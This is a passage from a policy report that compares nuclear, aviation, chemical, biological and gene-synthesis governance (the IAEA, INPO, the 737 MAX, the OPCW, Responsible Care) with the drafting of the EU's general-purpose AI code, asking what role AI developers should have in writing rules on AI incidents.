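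The first job is to detect governments that divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares what nuclear material it has and where. About 200 inspectors then check the declaration by visiting sites, taking samples and sealing containers so that nobody can open them unnoticed between visits. If the board finds a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board has reported Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

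These agreements bind only some countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, so the five official nuclear powers are exempt. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, yet they can sit on the IAEA's board and judge countries that did. An AI agency with the same exemption might inspect data centres everywhere except in the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

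The agency's second job is to prevent accidents, which it does mostly by advising. It publishes safety standards and sends teams of experts to assess how countries apply them. Findlay writes that even voluntary standards influence what governments do, but that countries tend to agree only on standards weak enough for all of them to accept. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, governments strengthened the safety system without adding compulsory inspections.

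People who call for "an IAEA for AI" could therefore mean either an inspectorate that can report to the Security Council or a body that publishes advice. A rule on reporting AI incidents is more like the IAEA's advisory work, because it deals mainly with accidents.

The agency also helped create a severity scale for nuclear events, much like the one OpenAI has proposed for AI incidents. The scale runs up to 7, and the country where an event happens assigns the rating. Japan's regulator first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident began. Some of the delay reflected uncertainty about how much radiation had escaped. With a common scale, everyone knows what a 7 means, but someone with access to the facts still has to rate the event honestly and early.

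Findlay considers it a flaw that the IAEA kept the nuclear industry at arm's length. Governments did not invite companies to join their delegations to its conferences, reasoning that companies could lobby at home. Uranium mining companies did so successfully in at least one case, pressing governments to exempt natural uranium from safeguards. Findlay recommends that an AI body include companies from the start, because companies drive AI, whereas governments drove nuclear technology in the 1950s. He mentions the International Labour Organization, where employers vote, as an alternative model.

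That is a good reason to consult developers early. It is a weaker reason to give them votes, since Findlay does not show that the IAEA would have made plants safer if power companies had voted on its standards. (The publisher, Microsoft, is itself an AI developer and would benefit if governments took his advice, though he is an independent scholar of the agency.)

### Responsibility without a vote

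States adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* in 1994. Article 9 places "prime responsibility" for a plant's safety on the licence holder, usually a power company, and requires each government to ensure that the licence holder meets it. Licence holders had no vote on this duty and have none on the nuclear liability treaties. Article 8 requires each country to have a regulator with enough authority, money and expertise, and to keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy.

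Governments enforce these duties on companies through national law. At the international level, each government writes a report on its own plants, and the others read it and ask questions at a review meeting. The convention has no penalty for a poor report. A Swiss amendment that would have required countries to improve older plants as well as new ones failed to win consensus in 2015, and governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

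Operators can contribute to this process even though they cannot vote. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, prepared for the April 2026 review meeting, includes a long section written by INPO, the operators' own institute. An AI treaty could similarly let developers write a clearly labelled part of a government's report, so that readers would know which claims about a company's safety came from the industry.

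### Operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, after realising that an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. Every US nuclear operator belongs to it. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies, and the companies' dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million.

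INPO's main tool is the peer review, in which staff from other companies help to inspect a plant. It works as follows:

1. A team of about 18 to 25 experts visits the plant, roughly every four years, with a smaller visit in between.
2. The team watches people at work, including control room crews as they deal with a simulated emergency.
3. It compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which often demand more than the law does.
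4. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and tells the company's chief executive the results in person.
5. INPO checks whether the company has fixed the problems. If the company does not respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and finally suspend its membership.

The reports are confidential. Members may not pass them on or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and try to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would not speak frankly if outsiders could read what they said. The confidentiality also keeps people who live near a plant from finding out its score.

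One outsider that receives the reports is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators, and a plant's results affect what its owner pays for insurance. NEIL also requires its members to belong to INPO, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a paper on what AI could learn from nuclear insurance. US rules require operators to insure their plants against accident damage, so a company that INPO suspended could have trouble meeting that requirement.

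Confidentiality is also limited when INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule. INPO tells the company, which is supposed to inform the NRC. If the company does not, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC finds out, according to the NRC report.

AI developers could use a similar arrangement to discuss near misses in private while keeping a public duty to report serious incidents. The Standards Authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could organise the peer reviews. But it has no equivalent of the NRC, which can take away a plant's licence, and it would have to decide whom to tell if a member hid a break-in.

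WANO extends peer review to the rest of the world. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl explosion, and companies on both sides of the Cold War joined. Its Atlanta centre, which INPO runs, serves all US nuclear utilities and two Chinese power companies. This is an encouraging precedent for American and Chinese AI developers, whose governments may find it hard to agree on a treaty. However, INPO writes that in recent years complex US export controls have reduced how much it shares abroad. Those controls would probably restrict AI developers more, because an engineer who inspected a rival's safeguards might also learn how to build a better model.

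### How well did peer review work?

The best-known evidence comes from *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The book describes an extraordinary transformation in American nuclear safety after Three Mile Island and credits much of it to self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' shared fate, which gave each a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

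INPO reports that American plants now typically produce more than 93% of the electricity they could, and that workers' radiation doses are near record lows. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every US operator joined, leaving no similar American plants outside the scheme for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and owners had a commercial reason to avoid breakdowns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) calls nuclear power an "unusually effective case" of self-regulation, and the 2024 insurance paper reaches the same conclusion. Both rely partly on Rees's work, so they add little independent evidence.

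Even Rees attributed the success to more than goodwill. In a later article with Neil Gunningham, he pointed to peer pressure, the industry's shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of tougher regulation. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the threat mattered. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left in early 1988.

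The two bodies can also fail together. In autumn 2001 NRC inspectors feared corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002 workers checked the reactor and found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel of the reactor vessel. Peer reviews had not exposed the problem in time either. In 2003 INPO began special reviews of the parts of a reactor where such leaks occur.

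This record supports peer review as an addition to public regulation. It gives little support to an industry body that works alone, and it provides almost no evidence on whether operators should vote on public rules, because INPO never had a vote on them.

### Fukushima: a captured regulator

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed a ten-member commission that included scientists, lawyers and a local resident. After 900 hours of hearings, the commission concluded in July 2012 that the accident was "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's operator (DW, *Japan's 'man-made' disaster*, 2012). It also described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator as "regulatory capture" (Nuclear Engineering International, *A manmade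 accident*).

The commission's evidence went beyond a close relationship between regulators and the industry. It found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. In the 1990s, another Japanese safety body decided that operators did not need to prepare for a long power cut, then asked the operators to write the justification. The industry also lobbied against stricter rules that could have forced it to shut plants or helped residents who were suing it. These findings come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard because they identify a public interest, a retreat from it and the industry's part in that retreat.

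Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety throughout this period. Yet its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which was hard to reconcile with Article 8's requirement to separate regulation from promotion. Other governments could raise this at review meetings but could not make Japan change it. TEPCO belonged to WANO, whose reviews then focused on how staff ran a plant and largely left its design to regulators. Japan set up a more independent regulator in September 2012, eighteen months after the accident.

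Keeping companies out of the international body therefore did not protect the Japanese public, because the capture happened within Japan. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if it left enforcement to a national agency whose government also wanted its developers to win a race. It would help if the international body could send inspectors without an invitation and publish their findings.

### How states make aviation rules

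Fifty-two countries negotiated the treaty behind ICAO in Chicago in 1944, and 193 now belong. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe its procedure in the aviation chapter of Microsoft's collection. A new safety standard normally goes through these steps:

1. ICAO's council, made up of 36 governments, refers a problem to a commission of 19 experts whom states have nominated.
2. A technical panel studies the problem and drafts a standard.
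3. The council adopts the standard if two-thirds of its members, or 24 governments, agree.
4. All member states then have three months to object. A majority of them, at least 97, can stop the standard.
5. Each state writes the standard into its own law or notifies ICAO of a "difference", which is a public statement of how its rules will deviate.

Industry has influence at the second step. Governments set the goals and approve the result, but they leave much of the technical work to industry experts. Associations of airlines and manufacturers can also attend ICAO's assembly but cannot vote. Heffernan and Schwartz say that panel experts give objective advice and do not represent any state. That may often be true, but a manufacturer's engineer could still honestly prefer a standard that the company's aircraft already meet.

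The right to file a difference makes it easier to adopt demanding standards, because a reluctant country can opt out of a standard without blocking it for everyone else. If an AI body adopted a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the United States might give notice that its companies would have 30 days. Australia would then know this and could set a stricter condition for companies selling in Australia.

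ICAO audits national regulators but cannot punish a country that falls short of its standards. Other countries can, however, restrict that country's airlines. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's oversight did not meet ICAO standards. It barred Mexican airlines from adding services to the United States until September 2023, when it restored Mexico's rating. This works because an airline must land in a country to serve it, and that country can turn it away. A government can block an AI company's website and stop local firms from buying its services, but it has far less control over a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

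Aviation also has a useful rule on who investigates an accident. Under an annex to the Chicago treaty, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The country that designed or built the aircraft may send a representative, and the manufacturer's engineers may come as that representative's advisers. Under an equivalent rule, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, with an American official taking part. OpenAI's engineers would have explained the logs but would not have controlled the findings.

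### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft

Before an airline can use a new type of aircraft, a national regulator must certify that the design is safe. The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. At Boeing, these "authorised representatives" checked whether the company's designs met federal rules. Boeing paid their salaries, but in this role they were supposed to represent the FAA.

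The argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft best. The 737 MAX shows how badly delegation can go wrong. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor had misreported the angle at which the wings met the air. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and had not told pilots about it.

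The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation that drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its findings on delegation include the following:

- In 2013 an authorised representative agreed with Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would help it avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.
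- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly. The concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate changes, and both problems later contributed to the crashes.
- A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.
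- On other safety questions, FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing.

The committee blamed the FAA's poor oversight on "regulatory capture". Its Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of it rests on Boeing's own emails and test records. Capture fits the fourth finding best, because FAA managers knew their experts' views and still sided with Boeing. The first three findings are mainly about concealment. A regulator with no sympathy for Boeing could have missed a danger that nobody reported to it, though it might have asked harder questions.

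Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system needed repair. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve manufacturers' representatives individually and required companies to disclose more about systems such as MCAS.

ICAO's voting rules had little to do with this, and ICAO had no power to ground the aircraft. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded it themselves, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Developers who only supplied experts to an AI body could still do serious damage if their own staff decided, in their home countries, whether a model had passed its tests.

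For that reason, it matters who employs the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies. If a public agency paid and protected them, they would be nearly the opposite of Boeing's representatives, because they would have an insider's access without owing the company their loyalty. If their promotions depended on the developer, they could face the same pressure as Boeing's representatives to keep a problem inside the company.

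### What carries over to AI

Nuclear inspectors look for physical material and equipment. To make a bomb, a country has to obtain uranium or plutonium, process it and shape it, and each stage needs equipment that inspectors can find. They can also compare the amount of material that enters a plant with the amount that leaves. That comparison does not work for AI models, because someone who steals a model's weights takes a copy and nothing is missing.

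The computers are easier to inspect than the models. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and ask what a company was using them for. The comparison with nuclear material therefore holds reasonably well for frontier training. It fails after training, because running a copy of the model takes much less equipment, and it would weaken further if developers found ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

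Access to a model also reveals less about its safety than access to an aircraft does about an aircraft's. Engineers can often calculate how much force a wing will bear, then check the result by bending one until it breaks. No comparable calculation shows what an AI agent will do on a task nobody has tried. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the comparison, lists this "black box" problem among AI's regulatory challenges, along with technology companies' control of the systems and unclear safety goals. It also describes a principle that some researchers want to borrow from nuclear regulation, requiring developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit before going ahead. The principle could apply to AI, but only as far as the available tests can measure those risks.

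The 737 MAX makes the contrast between aircraft and AI less sharp. Inspectors could not have discovered what MCAS would do by physically examining the aircraft, because the danger was in the software, and Boeing kept the relevant test results to itself. Modern aircraft already raise some of the problems people associate with AI, and to oversee either one, regulators need documents and honest witnesses.

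The largest difference may be how accidents come to light. Nobody could hide the loss of two airliners. Monitors at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. AI incidents can stay secret for much longer, as the Medicare breach did. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, so some failures may never affect anyone outside the company who could report them. Other AI incidents will be obvious, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers.

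Near misses are hard to see in all three fields. The hole at Davis-Besse grew unnoticed, and the flaw in MCAS also went unnoticed. AI could have an advantage here, because a developer can record almost every action an agent takes, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. But ICAO sets standards for flight recorders, and official investigators take charge of them after a crash, whereas an AI developer decides what to record and how long to keep it. An international rule could require developers to preserve the logs and give them to investigators after a serious incident.

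The shared fate that kept INPO's members cooperating is only partly present in AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that a catastrophe at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation. But in 1979 most American power companies had regional monopolies, so they could help one another without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a minor scandal at one may benefit the others. They also lack an equivalent of NEIL, the mutual insurer that charged companies more after a poor inspection. Governments could create a similar incentive by requiring developers to carry insurance, as the 2024 insurance paper recommends, though insurers would have few past accidents on which to base prices.

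## Chemical weapons, biological weapons and gene synthesis

Nuclear power began as a government project, and companies joined later. In chemistry and biotechnology, as in AI, private firms own most of the equipment and know best how to use it. Many of their products are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Chemical manufacturers helped shape a treaty that allows inspections of their own plants, while drug companies fought a similar plan for biology. Chemical and DNA companies have also written rules for themselves.

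### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Some ingredients of poison gas also go into pesticides, dyes and inks, so the treaty's negotiators needed a way to check that commercial factories were not making weapons.

American chemical companies were unlikely allies, because in the 1960s they had lobbied against an older ban on using poison gas. Their reputation then suffered badly over Agent Orange, the toxic defoliant US forces sprayed in Vietnam, and the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India. By 1990 the industry had changed sides, and Occidental Chemical refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas.

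Supporting a ban was easier than agreeing to inspections, which divided the big producers. In September 1989 Australia brought companies and more than 60 governments together in Canberra to break the impasse, as Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* recounts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, manufacturers representing 95% of the world's producers promised to help achieve a global ban, after months of private talks between the American, European, Japanese and Australian industries. Developing countries were the last to agree, because they feared a ban would hold back their economies.

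The pledge did not give companies control of the text. The Australian delegation's scientific adviser, Bob Mathews, drafted crucial technical parts, including the lists of chemicals, and helped widen the inspection of industry. Governments also ran trial inspections at working plants, including one the United States held in West Virginia in early 1989. The trials let negotiators and plant managers find out what an inspector needed to see and what a company could safely keep covered.

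Large American companies supported the finished treaty but worried about industrial espionage, since inspectors might come from countries with competing firms. In the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), analysts working for the US Congress concluded that inspections might increase this threat only slightly, because spies had many other methods. Companies also obtained several protections:

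- A plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals has to declare itself only if it produced more than 200 tonnes in the previous year, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.
- Inspectors give such a plant five days' notice and stay for no more than 24 hours. Plants that handle more dangerous chemicals get less notice and longer visits.
- No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year at plants in the two lowest-risk groups.
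- A company can cover sensitive equipment, and its government can negotiate an agreement on what inspectors may examine at a particular site.

In exchange, companies accepted routine inspections, which require no evidence of wrongdoing. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American trade association warned that rejecting the treaty could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports.

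Five days' notice of an inspection is tolerable for a chemical plant, because traces of production are hard to remove, but an AI developer could delete its logs in seconds.

### Two hundred inspections a year

Only states adopted the convention, and only states vote in the body that runs it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has 193 members and its own inspectors. Companies report to their own governments, which pass the information to the OPCW. British officials, for example, have 90 days after the end of each year to send in that year's data, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

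OPCW inspectors visit a larger share of the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. The table gives the 2024 figures from OPCW (2025).

| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: chemicals with few uses except as weapons | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2: dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | 374 | 10 | 3% |
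| Other organic chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At that pace, inspectors would reach an ordinary chemical plant about once every 32 years. They carried out another 200 inspections in 39 countries in 2025, and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, the level before the COVID-19 pandemic. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warned in March that travel costs and worsening security might make the full 2026 programme impossible.

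Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led to requests for more information in a plant's declaration. These results are reassuring about declared plants, but a government that wants to cheat will probably do so elsewhere. Syria's former government hid much of its weapons programme by leaving it out of its declaration. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none had done so by the end of 2024.

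The OPCW also compares what exporting and importing countries report about the same shipment. For 2023, the reports disagreed on 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, or 70%. An AI body could do the same if both the developer and the victim had to report a break-in. The chemical figures suggest that it would first need precise definitions, because honest mismatches would otherwise make suspicious ones hard to find.

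OPCW inspectors depend heavily on governments. In November 2025, 62 member states had no law, or only a partial one, to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Its staff cannot take up a case on their own initiative. Members had also paid their dues so late that the OPCW emptied its reserve fund in October 2025.

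### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add checks, and by spring 2001 their chairman had produced a full draft. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories every year, and created an organisation to visit some of them and investigate suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could rescue it, and the negotiations collapsed.

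The American drug companies' association, PhRMA, had opposed routine visits for years, though it could accept investigations where there was strong evidence of a violation. Its members feared losing trade secrets. A company may spend years improving the microbe that produces a drug, and a thief needs only a tiny sample to grow more of it. Companies also worried that news of a visit would make the public suspect them of making weapons. Industry groups in Europe and Japan took a similar position. The problem of theft is even more acute for an AI developer, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product.

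The US ambassador to the talks, Donald Mahley, said that the draft would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". Business secrets were therefore part of the official case, but the government had reasons of its own:

- It thought that visits would not catch cheats, because a weapons programme can fit into a small building and uses the same equipment as legitimate research.
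- It did not want to expose its work on defences against germ weapons.
- It feared that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

The second reason was at least partly genuine. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American defence projects, including a small test plant that officials had built from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same.

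The drug industry probably did more to weaken the protocol than to block it. American negotiators had pressed for limited visits partly on its behalf, and the 2001 draft gave host countries considerable control over what visitors could see. The United States still rejected it. European governments heard similar complaints from their own drug companies but were willing to accept the draft. Chemical companies had also feared espionage, and governments that wanted a chemical weapons treaty found ways to reassure them. In 2001 the US government did not want the protocol, and the drug industry's opposition made it easier to refuse.

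The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, writing in CBW Magazine (2025), thought governments were unlikely to strengthen it soon. They argued that any future attempt to do so would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry adopted its own code, Responsible Care, in October 1989, while governments were still negotiating the chemical weapons treaty. Polls at the time showed that most people had an unfavourable view of the industry. Jennifer Nash has observed that associations tend to impose such codes where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself.

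Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 practices. They required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the programme with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. US law required these plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated the pollution expected from a plant of a given size and type, so that they could compare how fast members and non-members improved.

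Members improved no faster than non-members. The study is better known for finding that members improved more slowly, but that result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The evidence that the programme had no benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to be members. Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half during the period, so the association could have cited real progress by its members that its code had not caused.

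Later research found that the effect depended on the type of harm. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported that the programme raised plants' toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it, but cut their accidents by roughly two-thirds. This is possibly because an explosion at one plant damages every company's reputation, while routine emissions attract little attention. If AI developers behaved similarly, a voluntary code might reduce highly publicised break-ins but do little about near misses that outsiders never hear about.

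King and Lenox also warned that a code can be a "smoke screen", because membership makes careful and careless companies look alike. They suggested that "informed outsiders", such as the public regulator behind INPO, should impose penalties. The chemical association moved in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

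King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required both members and non-members to publish comparable figures. AI has no such public record of incidents. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI adopted an incident code, outsiders could not tell whether its members had fewer incidents than other developers or only reported fewer.

### Gene synthesis: screening by those who choose to join

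Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company posts back the molecule. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but somebody might order DNA from a dangerous virus. In November 2009 five leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen their orders:

1. The company compares each gene that a customer orders with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins.
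2. An expert examines any worrying match.
3. The company checks who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose.
4. It refuses suspicious orders and keeps records in case the authorities need them.

No law required this, and the US government did not finish its own voluntary guidance until 2010. Competition made the protocol stricter. Earlier in 2009, two of the companies had proposed a cheaper, fully automated check, but they dropped it after rival firms promoted a code that kept human experts in the process.

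The consortium estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That offers limited protection, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen. Companies outside the consortium could also undercut members on price, because screening costs money. Partial coverage works better for pollution, since every plant that cuts its emissions makes the air cleaner. An AI incident code would resemble both cases, because each developer that warned its victims promptly would do some good, but a single careless developer could still cause a disaster.

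Membership did not guarantee good screening either. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, including consortium members. Thirty-six shipped the DNA. LawAI lists the consortium among the more successful voluntary rules. The consortium did create a norm where none had existed, but the test suggests that a determined buyer could get round the screening.

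In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise the DNA that encodes them. They had privately told the software's suppliers about the problem, and the suppliers' improved programs then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. If a government wrote a fixed technical rule without these companies, the rule could soon be out of date.

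Governments have slowly begun to make screening compulsory. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025, as it was taking effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days and to add penalties, including up to five years without federal research funds. They missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan, published that July, again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen.

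These American measures work through research funding, so they do not cover private buyers who spend their own money. Two proposed laws are meant to close that gap. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening mandatory for suppliers in the EU. In early 2026 US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department write mandatory rules.

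Some consortium members favour compulsory screening, which would impose the same costs on their competitors. Their support is self-serving, but the public shares their interest here, because suppliers that do not screen are the main danger. AI developers that report incidents have a similar reason to want a law requiring all developers to report, since an honest report could send their customers to a rival that does not.

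### Inspection, penalties and shared interest

The cases differ in who checks the companies, what happens to companies that break the rules, and how much the companies wanted the rules.

| Case | Who adopted the rules | Who checks | Penalties | Companies' interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States | International inspectors | National criminal law; a state can lose its vote | Reputation and access to trade |
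| Draft biological protocol | Nobody | International visitors, under the draft | None took effect | Mainly to avoid routine visits |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Companies | Each company | Expulsion, which the association never used | A shared reputation |
| Gene-synthesis consortium | Companies | Mostly each company | Loss of membership | Preventing misuse, but at a cost that rivals could avoid |

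Four cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most, but they suggest that a shared interest helps companies agree on a rule without ensuring that they follow it. The members of Responsible Care all wanted a better reputation, but because nobody checked on them, a company could benefit without following the rules. The chemical treaty relies less on goodwill because inspectors can visit a company whether or not it still supports the treaty.

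The chemical treaty is also a less encouraging precedent for AI than it first appears, because it banned products that most chemical companies did not sell. Those companies gave up little except some privacy. A rule on AI incidents would apply to developers' main products, so they would need a stronger reason to accept inspection. Conditions on market access could provide one, much as the chemical treaty restricts trade with countries that have not joined.

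Chemical companies had no vote on the chemical weapons treaty, but negotiators still learned from them through consultation and trial inspections. AI developers and governments could hold similar trials now, before anyone drafts a treaty. For example, a public inspector could investigate a simulated break-in at a developer's offices. Both sides would learn which logs an outsider needs, how long an investigation takes and which trade secrets need protection.

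## AI rules that developers have already helped to write

Seven sets of AI rules that developers have helped to write or have signed offer more direct evidence of how they would behave in a rule-making body than other industries can. The most informative is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Three drafts were published before the final version, so outsiders can compare what companies asked for with what changed.

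### Who wrote the EU's code

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that make general-purpose models, but only in broad terms. For instance, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code of practice describes how they can do so. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, argues that the Act left so much to the code because technology companies had lobbied against stricter binding duties in 2023.

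Companies did not hold the pen. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the code, as Euronews (2025) reported. They worked in rounds:

1. The experts published a draft.
2. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment in meetings, or in writing within two weeks.
3. The experts also held separate workshops with the companies whose models the code would cover.
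4. They revised the text and began the next round.
5. After the last round, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives assessed the final text.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. Formally, the EU only consulted developers, though more closely than it consulted anyone else. Drug companies have a larger formal role at the International Council for Harmonisation, where industry experts help to write the guidelines.

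### Separate workshops for the companies

The European Commission's March 2025 account, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that model providers had their own workshops because the code was addressed mainly to them. It adds that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was ensuring that the discussions were transparent.

Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the other participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise to share them. About half of the companies invited to these workshops were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that leading US providers also had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

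Civil society groups mostly took part in large online meetings. They had to submit questions in advance through a polling tool, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes from other participants. Participants could speak only if they had a slot, and they could react with emojis but not write in a chat. The Commission's timetable shows a fourth round of workshops for providers in March 2025. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

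Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers in the process. They did outnumber developers, but a large company could assign a team of lawyers and engineers to the process, while a small charity might have had only one person to follow all of it.

The Commission also hired three outside organisations with ties to the industry to help run the process. One of them, the consultancy Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while working on the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments before they reached the drafters. A professor the group consulted said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The two campaign groups took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code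 of Conduct* (2025).

### What changed between the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft set out the changes they wanted. Both companies used identical words to ask the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination out of the list of risks that developers must always assess. The drafters made this change in the third draft. The table shows what happened to this change and two others in the final code, which came out after the group's investigation.

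| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | An example to consider when a developer draws up its own list of risks |
| Training data from other companies | Developers check it for copyright problems | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to get information about it | No separate measure |
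| Copyright-infringing uses of a model | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output | Safeguards against infringing output, and a ban in the terms of use |

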